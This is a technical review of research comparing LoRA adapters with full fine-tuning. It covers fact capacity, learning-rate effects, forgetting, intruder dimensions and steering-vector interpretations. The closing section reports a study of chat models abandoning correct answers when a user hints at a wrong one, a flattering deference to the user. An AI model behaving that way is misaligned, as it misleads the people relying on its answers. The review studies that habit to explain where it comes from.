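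An adapter can store only a limited number of new facts, however. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024 on invented phone books and on false statements that contradicted what the model knew. At any fixed rank, accuracy fell once the dataset became large enough, and at lower ranks it fell with smaller datasets. The measured limit depends partly on training time. Tan and colleagues found that stopping after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 reduced an adapter's measured capacity by 14 to 34%.

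Training Llama-3.1 on far fewer new facts than its adapter could hold still damaged its other knowledge. After Pletenev and colleagues trained it on ten unknown facts, 409 of the 2,732 facts it had known firmly became unknown, and its MMLU score fell from 67.7% to 61.5%. The original model had declined to answer about 15% of the questions, but the tuned one never did. Models trained on ten facts also answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times, while the original model's most common answer came up 661 times.

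This resembles an effect described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. But the number of new facts can't be the only cause, because training on 50 facts harmed MMLU less (66.0%) than training on ten. The learning rate was 20 times the one Kaplan and colleagues used, and training on ten examples in batches of 16 took about ten steps, so a few very large steps may have done most of the damage.

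### Which kinds of information are easy to teach

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) report a result that at first seems to support the style-only view. They used LoRA to tune Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro either to write in one of ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, or to learn about events from 259 Wikipedia articles. Another model matched the answers to their intended tones 96.3% of the time. The model tuned on the articles answered only 11% of questions about them correctly, even after 40 training passes.

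But these two tasks differ in more than whether they teach style or facts. A tone takes only a few bits to specify, while the articles contain hundreds of separate details, many of them numbers. The tone examples also had the same format as the test, whereas the model had to learn the events from long articles and then answer direct questions about them.

Zhao and colleagues varied these factors separately, using invented facts about real and fictional subjects and about characters for the model to play. Several of them made a large difference:

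- Training on questions and answers worked much better than training on articles, even when the test was to fill in a missing part of an article.
- Numbers were harder to learn than other details. A tuned model might give 912 donors instead of 578, which is the right order of magnitude but the wrong number.
- Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the researchers increased the training data in proportion.
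- Models that could answer a direct question about a fact often failed to use it in a longer chain of reasoning.

By contrast, it made little difference whether a fact was about the outside world or about the model's own character. Zhao and colleagues conclude that teaching a style and teaching knowledge are not fundamentally different. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because most of the information about a character was also factual, such as how many miles of hiking trails a park ranger knows. But it shows that the 11% score reflects how they presented the information as well as what kind of information it was.

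Back and colleagues found the same advantage for questions and answers. They trained adapters on recent research papers and had a model grade answers to questions about the papers. Training on generated questions and answers instead of the original text raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 3.19 to 5.89, and Qwen3-8B's from 4.59 to 5.41.

### Why LoRA seemed to learn only style

Ghosh and colleagues trained on general instruction data and concluded that LoRA teaches a model only how to begin its responses and what style to use. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00005, and found that a model trained with LoRA learned thousands of facts. Differences in the training data, the number of passes over it and the tests can account for most of the contradiction.

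General instruction data provides a weaker training signal for learning facts. The base model can already predict much of a typical response, and an unfamiliar fact may take up three tokens out of 200. In Kaplan and colleagues' data, the whole response is a short answer, and the model does not know half of the answers. So once the model has learned the format, almost all of the remaining loss comes from missing facts.

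The number of passes over the training data matters because the model learns the format first. Ghosh and colleagues stopped after three passes. Kaplan and colleagues continued until learning leveled off, and report that LoRA learned more slowly than full fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues' larger datasets added training steps but not passes, so we can't tell from the flat token shift they found what more repetition would do.

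Their tests also could not have detected much factual learning, because the LoRA models were never asked about facts that were in the training data but unknown to the base model. An adapter could have learned hundreds of such facts without noticeably changing the average token shift or the ratings.

LoRA still seems likely to have learned very few facts in the experiment, since training made only three passes over varied instructions. If so, the cause was probably this training setup rather than a limit of low-rank adapters.

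Kaplan and colleagues' test on Alpaca includes most of what a direct check would need. They used a model to find the factual claims in the training examples and turn them into questions, then sorted those questions by whether the base model could answer them. Someone could train an adapter on the same examples for three passes and then test the adapted model on the questions the base model always got wrong.

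## Whether low rank or learning rate keeps the change small

Ghosh and colleagues found that LoRA changed a model's predictions less than full fine-tuning, but they trained both with the same learning rate. The change may have been small because the adapter's rank was low, or because that learning rate was too low for LoRA. Other researchers have since varied rank and learning rate separately. Their results suggest that the learning rate accounts for much of the difference, though probably not all of it.

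### Learning and forgetting in code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction tuning, they made up to 16 passes over questions with answers, about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. The adapters covered every weight matrix in the transformer layers.

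They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and with GSM8K. These are the scores after 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining or four passes of instruction tuning, except that the full fine-tuning score for code instructions comes from its best point, after eight passes:

| Training | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
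| Code, continued pretraining | 16.2% | 19.6% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 15.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 29.3% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 35.8% | 41.7% | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 58.0% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 64.2% |

In continued pretraining, no adapter matched full fine-tuning. After 20 billion tokens of mathematical text, the rank-16 adapter had gained almost nothing over the base model's 14.5% on GSM8K. In instruction tuning, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on code and closed most of the gap on mathematics.

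The learning rate may explain part of the gap in continued pretraining on code, where LoRA and full fine-tuning both used a rate of 0.00001. It can't easily explain the gap in mathematics, because LoRA's rate there was four times that of full fine-tuning and LoRA still fell further behind.

To measure forgetting, Biderman and colleagues averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After four passes over the code instructions, the average was 65.2% with rank 16, 63.1% with rank 256 and 51.2% with full fine-tuning. The rank-256 adapter learned as much code as full fine-tuning and forgot far less. Models trained with weight decay or attention dropout, two standard ways of restraining training, learned and forgot about as much as those trained with full fine-tuning alone.

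LoRA also preserved more of the base model's variety than full fine-tuning did. When the researchers sampled 50 solutions to each programming problem, the base model produced the most distinct solutions, LoRA fewer, and full fine-tuning the fewest.

The results for mathematics were the opposite. Full fine-tuning scored 64.1% on GSM8K after two passes and 59.9% on the older abilities. The rank-256 adapter needed four passes to reach 62.5% on GSM8K, and by then it had the same 59.9% on the older abilities. Full fine-tuning therefore learned more with the same loss of older abilities on one of the two instruction datasets in the study most often cited for LoRA's protective effect.

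### When an adapter runs out of room

John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines studied when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512, making one pass over Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset, or over part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. They tried a range of learning rates for every rank and for full fine-tuning. At each training step they took the lowest loss any rate had reached, so that a badly chosen rate would not disadvantage either method.

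Loss fell along nearly the same line for full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters. With low-rank adapters, it followed that line at first, then kept falling but more slowly, and this slowdown generally came sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interprets this as the adapter running out of capacity. High-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning less closely in a model with one billion weights, doing better on one dataset and worse on the other.

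The early agreement between ranks has a simple explanation. The adapter's contribution can be written as a sum of r rank-one pieces:

(α/r)BA = α × (1/r) × Σᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ, with i running from 1 to r,

where bᵢ is a column of B and aᵢ a row of A. Every piece starts from the same random distribution, so the expected first update is the same for each. If α is fixed, dividing by r turns the sum into an average, and the expected change to the weights doesn't depend on how many pieces there are. A rank-4 adapter and a rank-256 adapter therefore begin by changing the model about equally. Low rank limits what the adapter can learn later, but it does not make the first steps smaller.

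In their experiments on forgetting, Biderman and colleagues set α to twice the rank, which cancels the division by r, so their adapters added the pieces up instead of averaging them. By the same argument, a rank-256 adapter should initially change the weights 16 times as much as a rank-16 adapter with the same learning rate. For code instructions, they halved the learning rate at rank 256, which still leaves a factor of eight. Larger steps may therefore cause some of the forgetting that appears to increase with rank. By this estimate, the initial changes at ranks 64 and 256 differed by a factor of only two, and after 16 passes forgetting was about equal, with scores of 51.0% and 51.7% on the older abilities.

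### The factor of ten

In the experiments by Thinking Machines, the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The factor was 9.8 in a formula fitted to sweeps of 14 Llama and Qwen models. The best LoRA rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Biderman and colleagues had found similar ratios with a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). On code, their best rates were 0.0005 for LoRA and 0.00005 for full fine-tuning; on mathematics, they were 0.0002 and 0.00001. An outside replication, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, also found a factor of about ten, using Qwen3-4B and 6,400 examples.

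Part of the reason is that B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect on the model until B grows. The same nominal learning rate therefore produces slower progress early on, and Thinking Machines estimates that the best factor is closer to 15 in runs of under about 100 steps. The exact size of the factor remains unexplained. A simple calculation predicts that it should equal the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and an α of 32.

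The factor also depends on how the adapter is scaled. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports scaling rules under which a learning rate chosen for LoRA carries over to full fine-tuning. A factor of ten is a rule of thumb for common settings, and low-rank updates do not require it.

With large batches, LoRA also reached a higher loss than full fine-tuning on a 10,000-example dataset. Raising the rank did not help, so this difference has little to do with rank. Thinking Machines attributes it to LoRA training a product of two matrices, which behaves differently from training one matrix directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so the problem is easy to avoid.

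### Equal loss and equal behavior

Thinking Machines measured log loss in its supervised experiments and did not grade the models' answers. Training made only one pass over the data, so each example was new to the model and a low loss can't come from memorized examples. But two models with the same average loss can still behave differently.

In an invented answer of 100 tokens, one token states the crucial fact. The first model gives that token a probability of 50% and each of the others 90%. The second gives it only 5% but each of the others 92.1%. Both models have a total loss of about 11.1 nats, because the second model's small improvement in predicting ordinary wording offsets the tenfold drop in the probability of the fact.

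The company also has a commercial interest in the result. According to timkellogg.me's *ThinkyMachines* (2025), it announced its first product, a LoRA training service called Tinker, the same week it published the study. The replication makes the main finding easier to trust, but it followed the same design and adds no evidence about whether the models behave alike.

### Comparing the methods across learning rates

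Biderman and colleagues compared each method at the learning rate that taught the new task best, whereas Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained Llama-2-7B at four learning rates for each method, with ranks of 16, 64 and 256. Each run made one pass over the same mathematics instructions, and they tested the model's mathematics and general knowledge at checkpoints saved every 500 steps. They ran similar experiments on a 123-million-weight GPT-2 that they had pretrained themselves, measuring forgetting by the loss on ordinary web text.

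For each method, they then kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint of that method clearly beat on both measures. In the GPT-2 experiments, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The Llama-2-7B results followed the same pattern. On the GPT-2 mathematics task, LoRA was tried with five learning rates at each of four ranks and full fine-tuning with only four learning rates, so having more attempts does not explain full fine-tuning's better results.

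This seems to contradict Biderman and colleagues, but an invented example shows how both results can be true:

| | New task | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, best rate for the new task | 65% | 55% |
| Full fine-tuning, lower rate | 63% | 61% |
| LoRA, best rate for the new task | 62% | 59% |

LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning when we compare the first and last rows, but full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate learns more and forgets less than LoRA. Liu and colleagues reproduced the earlier pattern when they picked only the best rate for mathematics, and the pattern reversed when they picked lower rates.

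Two other results are evidence against the idea that low rank protects against forgetting. In the GPT-2 experiments, higher ranks generally gave a better balance of learning and forgetting. When each Llama-2-7B adapter used its best learning rate for mathematics, the rank-64 adapter forgot more than the rank-256 adapter. The rank-256 adapter's best rate was lower because its training had failed at the highest rate.

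The finding may not extend to code. Liu and colleagues list LoRA settings only for mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning offered the better balance. In Biderman and colleagues' study, LoRA had its clearest advantage on code instructions, and a low enough learning rate might not remove that advantage.

Other evidence suggests that LoRA itself offers some protection against forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that models trained with LoRA forgot less than fully fine-tuned models that fitted the new task equally well. The same paper reports that LoRA models forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones at high learning rates, so a high enough learning rate can apparently cancel out any protection LoRA provides.

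### Why smaller steps preserve more

Liu and colleagues offer an approximation that helps explain why a small reduction in learning can save a lot of older knowledge. For a small change ΔW to one weight matrix,

- change in the loss on the new task ≈ ⟨ΔW, G⟩
- forgetting ≈ ½ E‖ΔWx‖²

where G is the gradient for the new task, ⟨ΔW, G⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and E is an average over inputs x from the pretraining data. The first expression is linear in ΔW and the second is quadratic. Pretraining leaves the model near a minimum of its original loss, so small moves in any direction barely raise that loss, while large ones raise it steeply. Halving the change halves the learning but cuts the forgetting to a quarter. Rank doesn't appear in either formula, although it restricts which changes are possible.

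Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, examined the size of the individual steps rather than the total change. They tuned four models with about one billion weights each on conversations, using a range of learning rates, and compared the results at the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability. All had fitted the new data equally well, so learning more doesn't explain the extra forgetting. The result is also direct evidence that models with equal training loss can behave differently.

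At any given training loss, the models' internal representations had rotated further from those of the base model when the learning rate was higher. Within a single step, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step's size, while the improvement in loss grew more slowly because large steps began to overshoot.

Suppose a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, and a step of size 0.5 lowers it by 0.375. Lowering the loss by 3 then takes six large steps or eight small ones. If each step rotates the representations by an amount equal to its size, and these rotations add up, the large steps rotate them by 6 units in total, while the small steps reach the same loss with only 4.

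The effect also depends on the base model. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues found that this makes a model "sharper", meaning that a small change to its weights alters its predictions more. For SmolLM3-3B, forgetting rose sharply when later tuning started from checkpoints from this phase. A learning rate that causes little forgetting in one base model may therefore cause much more in another.

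In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose the right software tool and inputs for a request. A lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score by 1.03 percentage points, or about one question on the 97-question test, but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's other abilities. Choosing the settings by the tool score alone would have favored the version that lost far more of those abilities.

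### A fixed learning rate can decide the winner

Researchers often compare versions of LoRA at a single learning rate. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues surveyed 64 papers that proposed improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at only one rate. When they tested nine of these versions over a wide range of rates, each version's best score was within one or two percentage points of plain LoRA's.

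One of the nine, PiSSA, starts the adapter from the strongest directions in the original weight matrix instead of from zero. These are its scores on mathematics with Gemma-3-1B, at rank 128 and with 64 examples per batch:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000036 | 10.8% | 15.6% |
| 0.00011 | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.00020 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

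At the lowest of these learning rates, PiSSA leads plain LoRA by almost five points, and at the highest it trails by more than four. Their best scores differ by only 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues attribute the methods' different responses to learning rate to their different starting points. For Qwen3-0.6B, the loss curved about ten times as sharply at PiSSA's starting point as at plain LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower.

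They did not include full fine-tuning or measure forgetting. But full fine-tuning differs from LoRA more than PiSSA does, so comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA at the same learning rate is at least as likely to mislead as comparing PiSSA with LoRA that way.

### What this means for the token comparison

If the best learning rate for LoRA was also about ten times that for full fine-tuning in Ghosh and colleagues' setup, their shared rate of 0.00005 was too low for LoRA, too high for full fine-tuning, or both. Either error would exaggerate the difference in token shift between the two methods. This is an inference from other experiments, since Ghosh and colleagues did not report results at other rates.

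The best available check comes from Biderman and colleagues, who also tuned Llama-2-7B on Tulu-V2-Mix, a base model and dataset that Ghosh and colleagues used too. After a search they settled on 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.000005 for full fine-tuning. They scored conversation with MT-Bench, on which the base model gets 2.74 out of 10:

| Measure | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
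| MT-Bench, 2 passes | 5.68 | 5.79 | 5.83 |
| GSM8K, 2 passes | 25.1% | 29.6% | 32.4% |
| Older abilities, 2 passes | 65.0% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Older abilities, 6 passes | 65.7% | 62.9% | 62.1% |

Full fine-tuning was no worse than LoRA at conversation, and after two passes it preserved the older abilities at least as well. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, which used the same base model and data, full fine-tuning was rated clearly less helpful than LoRA. The learning rate is not the only possible explanation for the difference, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions and the two teams used different tests and batch sizes. But the first result makes it hard to argue that updating all the weights on this dataset inevitably damages a model.

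Ghosh and colleagues' learning rate may have been too high for their batch size. Their choice seems to be supported by the sweep on code instructions, where 0.00005 was the best rate for full fine-tuning, but that sweep probably used the study's usual batches of 192 examples, while Ghosh and colleagues used batches of 32. Lee and colleagues found that the best rate for LoRA rises roughly in proportion to batch size. If the same holds for full fine-tuning, 0.00005 with batches of 192 corresponds to about 0.000008 with batches of 32. By the same conversion, Vicuna, the fully fine-tuned chat model with a small token shift, had about one-tenth of Ghosh and colleagues' learning rate.

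The learning rate of 0.00005 was probably low for LoRA but still high enough for it to learn, since Kaplan and colleagues' adapters learned new facts at the same rate. In the Gemma-3-1B experiments, plain LoRA reached about two-thirds of its best mathematics score at a similar rate, though those experiments used a different rank and scaling from Ghosh and colleagues'.

A low learning rate could also explain why LoRA's token shift stayed nearly flat over longer training runs. Rofin and colleagues found that a model's representations rotate mostly early in training, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, and only gradually afterward. If token shift behaves similarly, it would level off early at a value that depends on the learning rate. This is a conjecture, because their experiments did not measure token shift.

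Nobody seems to have repeated the token comparison with a separately tuned learning rate for each method. The nearest experiment is in *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026). As a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it generates the answer. Loos and Eberle trained rank-32 adapters on 12 narrow tasks, then copied these stored results from the tuned model into the original, which generated the answer with its own weights.

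The copied results were usually enough to make the original model behave like the tuned one for habits, such as always answering in German, but mostly not for skills, such as converting Georgian spelling to pronunciation. The researchers suggest that for the habits, LoRA may work by marking the prompt in a way that activates behavior the original model already has. This explanation resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, but it applies to only some of the tasks.

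Those results come from adapters trained at a low learning rate, 0.00001. When Loos and Eberle raised the rate, the tuned models relied less on the stored results for these habits, and full fine-tuning had the same effect. Larger steps within LoRA could thus produce a change that might look like a basic difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. However, the original models had already been tuned for chat, and the tasks were much narrower than general instruction data.

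A direct test would be to train models with LoRA at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, each over a range of learning rates, and plot token shift against loss on unseen instructions. If low rank keeps the shift small, LoRA models should shift fewer tokens than fully fine-tuned models with the same loss. If the learning rate is responsible, the two methods' results should largely overlap once each uses a suitable rate.

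## What the update does to the weight matrices

LoRA adapters often add a few strong new directions to a weight matrix, while full fine-tuning makes many small changes. The new directions cause part of LoRA's forgetting, but researchers can learn little from them about whether a model has learned style or facts.

### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits what a weight matrix does to its input into separate channels:

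W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each channel takes the input's component along a direction vᵢ, multiplies it by a strength σᵢ (the singular value), and outputs the result along a direction uᵢ. These directions are the singular vectors. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

A diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 has the four coordinate axes as its channels and those entries as their strengths. Adding 5uuᵀ, with u = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, is a rank-one update, like that of a rank-1 adapter, and it adds 1.25 to every entry of the matrix. The strengths become 6.15, 1.26, 1.15 and 1.04. The strongest channel now points along (0.515, 0.505, 0.495, 0.485), almost exactly u. Its cosine with each old direction is only about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 perpendicular.

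An update of the same norm does not have to create a new direction. Adding 5 to the first diagonal entry only strengthens the first channel, from 1.3 to 6.3. Adding 2.5 to all four diagonal entries strengthens every channel without changing the directions.

In four dimensions, every vector has an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 with one of the axes. In n dimensions the minimum is 1/√n, which is about 0.016 for a width of 4,096, so a vector can be nearly perpendicular to every old direction. Such a "new" direction can still be a new combination of existing features, like u in the example, which is an equal mixture of the four old directions.

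### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after tuning. They call a strong singular vector of the tuned matrix an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a threshold, such as 0.5. They mostly checked the ten strongest vectors in each matrix.

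Their models included RoBERTa-base, tuned on six classification tasks, and the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. The LoRA models had many intruder dimensions, and the fully fine-tuned models had almost none. The same was true of four LLaMA-7B models tuned on Alpaca, the comparison closest to general instruction tuning, although different developers had trained these models and may have used different recipes. The exception was code, where LoRA and full fine-tuning looked much the same when the researchers also counted weaker singular vectors.

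Intruder dimensions seemed to disappear at high ranks. They appeared in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256, but not in a mathematics model with rank 2,048. In RoBERTa they were common up to rank 16 and rare at rank 64. The effect of rank is hard to isolate, though, because the learning rate in the RoBERTa experiments fell as the rank rose, from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. In a separate test at rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions.

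Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, found the opposite pattern in Mistral-7B. Between 49% and 91% of its matrices had an intruder dimension, depending on the rank, with the highest share at rank 256. Xie and Alanwar set α to twice the rank, so higher-rank adapters could make larger changes.

### Scaling the intruders down

To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

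W′ = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here σ, u and v belong to the intruder dimension. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the channel. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on text resembling the pretraining data. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, as percentage changes from the unmodified LoRA model:

| Training data and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
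|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Mathematics, 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| Mathematics, 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Code, 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Code, 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |
| Code, 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

A modest reduction in the intruder dimensions removed some of the forgetting and did little harm to the new skill. In RoBERTa, weakening a neighboring pretrained direction made forgetting worse, so the benefit depends on which strong direction is weakened. But intruder dimensions do hold some of what the model learned, since cutting them to 30% lowered the rank-16 mathematics model's accuracy by 15%.

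Most of the forgetting remained even at λ = 0.3, perhaps partly because a matrix can have several intruder dimensions and the test weakened only one. Intruder dimensions also can't explain forgetting under full fine-tuning, which produces hardly any and usually caused more forgetting in these experiments. Counting them may help compare two adapters, but it is a poor way to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

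### How strong an update has to be

In the four-by-four example, the update was much stronger than any of the old channels. Xie and Alanwar used only a real matrix's original singular values to calculate how strong a randomly oriented update must be to create an intruder dimension in it. Their prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices. Taking each adapter's median threshold as the prediction for all its matrices did about as well (83%), but that requires measuring the thresholds first.

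The calculation helps explain why full fine-tuning creates so few intruder dimensions. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and the strongest new direction was 100 to 200 times too weak to cross the threshold. By contrast, an adapter of rank r must fit its update into at most r directions.

Concentrated updates don't always produce intruder dimensions. With rank-256 adapters, they appeared in 91% of Mistral-7B's matrices but in none of OLMo-2-7B's. Lowering Mistral's learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0001 reduced its share to 27%. At the lower rate, perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) rose by 1.12 instead of 4.71, and the GSM8K score was 68.8% instead of 64.6%. Lower learning rates also preserved more of a model's older abilities in the learning-rate sweeps.

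General instruction data had a mild effect in one of these tests. A rank-16 adapter trained on a cleaned version of Alpaca would have had to be about 3.8 times as strong to create an intruder dimension in a typical matrix of Qwen2.5-7B. Doubling its strength raised perplexity only from 6.7 to 6.8. Ghosh and colleagues used a quarter of that adapter's learning rate and half its rank, so their adapters may also have had few intruder dimensions. But they used other base models, and nobody seems to have checked.

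### What singular values leave out

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix scales its inputs but not where it sends them. If we swap two rows of the diagonal matrix above, its four singular values stay the same, but two inputs now go to different outputs.

Real post-training also changes behavior while barely changing the relative sizes of the singular values. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that tuning multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor throughout a model. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared singular values before and after 29 training stages and found a cosine similarity above 0.9999 every time. Cosine similarity can't detect uniform rescaling, since doubling every singular value leaves it at 1.

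Qi and colleagues then removed the part of each update that changed the strengths of existing channels. They kept the parts that connected old input directions to different outputs or used directions outside the original channels. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had clearly helped, the average score on five mathematics tests changed by at most 4.3 points. The useful changes were therefore mostly to how the matrices connect inputs to outputs. But the removed part has only 4,096 of the 16.8 million numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 update, so a small effect is not very surprising.

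The exception was a small model trained on a much larger model's reasoning. Its score fell by 20.3 points, and it used "Wait" 171.7 times per answer instead of 46.4 and often failed to reach a conclusion. The researchers could not have predicted this particular failure from the size of the removed part. Weight analysis can locate a change and measure its size, but learning what the change does requires an intervention like this one, which shows the effect only on the behavior tested.

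The rank of a gradient is even less directly related to behavior. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) measured the effective rank of LoRA's gradients, a count of directions that depends on how evenly they share the total strength. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, while a split of 93% to 7% gives about 1.3. The average for rank-16 adapters was 1.3. Training seemed to push mostly in one direction, regardless of how many the adapter allowed.

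Steele tested only RoBERTa-base and an image model of similar size, with three to five random seeds, and assumes the low effective rank on empirical grounds without proving it. A gradient also shows how training is changing an adapter, not what the finished adapter contains. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured finished updates in RoBERTa models tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The update from a rank-768 adapter had an effective rank above 100 when α was twice the rank, and the update from full fine-tuning had an effective rank above 400.

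### Which layers the adapter changes

An adapter's position in the network matters as well as its size. Thinking Machines trained adapters on only the attention matrices or only the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. The attention adapter had rank 256 and 0.25 billion trainable parameters, while the feed-forward adapter had rank 128 and 0.24 billion. The feed-forward adapter did clearly better, and adding attention adapters to it didn't improve the results further.

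The result was similar in reinforcement learning on mathematics and for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. The result also fits the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that training only the attention weights of a small model taught it almost no new facts. But the supervised experiments measured only loss, so they can't show whether the attention adapters failed to learn style, facts or skills.

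### Adapters as added directions

Another way to interpret an adapter is to look at the vector it adds to a layer's output. For an input x, this vector is ΔWx (with α/r included in ΔW), which we can split into two parts:

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average input. The first part is the same for every input, and the second varies. If the first part accounts for most of the adapter's effect, the adapter acts like a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior.

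*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern on several narrow tasks. In one, the researchers trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the safe option in invented scenarios, without labeling any option as safe. The tuned model could then describe itself as cautious. Their rank-64 adapter, attached to one feed-forward layer, added vectors along almost the same line for both a training example and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The words closest to the vector they extracted included "lowering" and "cautious".

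A steering vector trained from scratch did as well as LoRA on this task and on tasks where the model had to identify a disguised city or function. This suggests that training activated concepts the model already had. Extracting a vector from the adapter was less reliable, and the extracted vector usually generalized worse than the adapter itself. Wang and colleagues ignored the sign when comparing directions, so their comparison does not rule out that the adapter pushes some inputs one way and others the opposite way.

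Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested the idea on 18 models with rank-8 adapters. The fixed part alone kept 85% of the adapter's improvement on 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks, and 74% on arbitrary rules such as a letter cipher. They conclude that the base model usually has the ability already and needs only a constant shift.

However, the two parts overlap in what they can do. Removing the fixed part left 61%, 75% or 84% of the improvement on the 17 tasks, depending on how it was removed. A constant vector can also contain new information, so a fixed direction doesn't imply that tuning taught only style. When Gröger and colleagues trained one vector per layer directly, the vectors learned the arbitrary rules as well as LoRA did, although the ability to use those rules came from the base model.

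Full fine-tuning produced nearly the same pattern. The changes it made to the model's activations had an average cosine of 0.90 with their shared direction, compared with 0.91 for LoRA. By this measure, the two methods look much more alike than they did in Ghosh and colleagues' token comparison. But most of the 18 models were already instruction-tuned, and the tasks were narrower than open-ended conversation.

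A fixed vector may not be quite enough for harder reasoning tasks. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors came close to full fine-tuning on mathematics, and that LoRA closed most of the remaining gap. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a rank-1 adapter recovered 73 to 90% of full fine-tuning's performance, and researchers could interpret many of its directions. But a direction that looks meaningful may not control the behavior it seems to represent. Steering with those directions gave inconclusive results, and noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal strength.

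### A case with general instruction data

Chat models often abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one, for example by writing "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied this habit, which emerges from general instruction tuning, in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They trained an adapter for the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such hints. In chat format, the adapted model abandoned correct answers after a hint at least as often as Tulu-3, which was trained from the same base on 939,000 examples.

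The habit of following hints relied on parts of the network that pretraining had already built. Most of the base models tested followed hints in plain text. In the models tuned on 200 examples, resetting eight attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) reversed 54 to 73% of the changed answers, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 3%. Here a small amount of instruction tuning seems to have activated an existing mechanism in a new format, as expected under the superficial alignment hypothesis.

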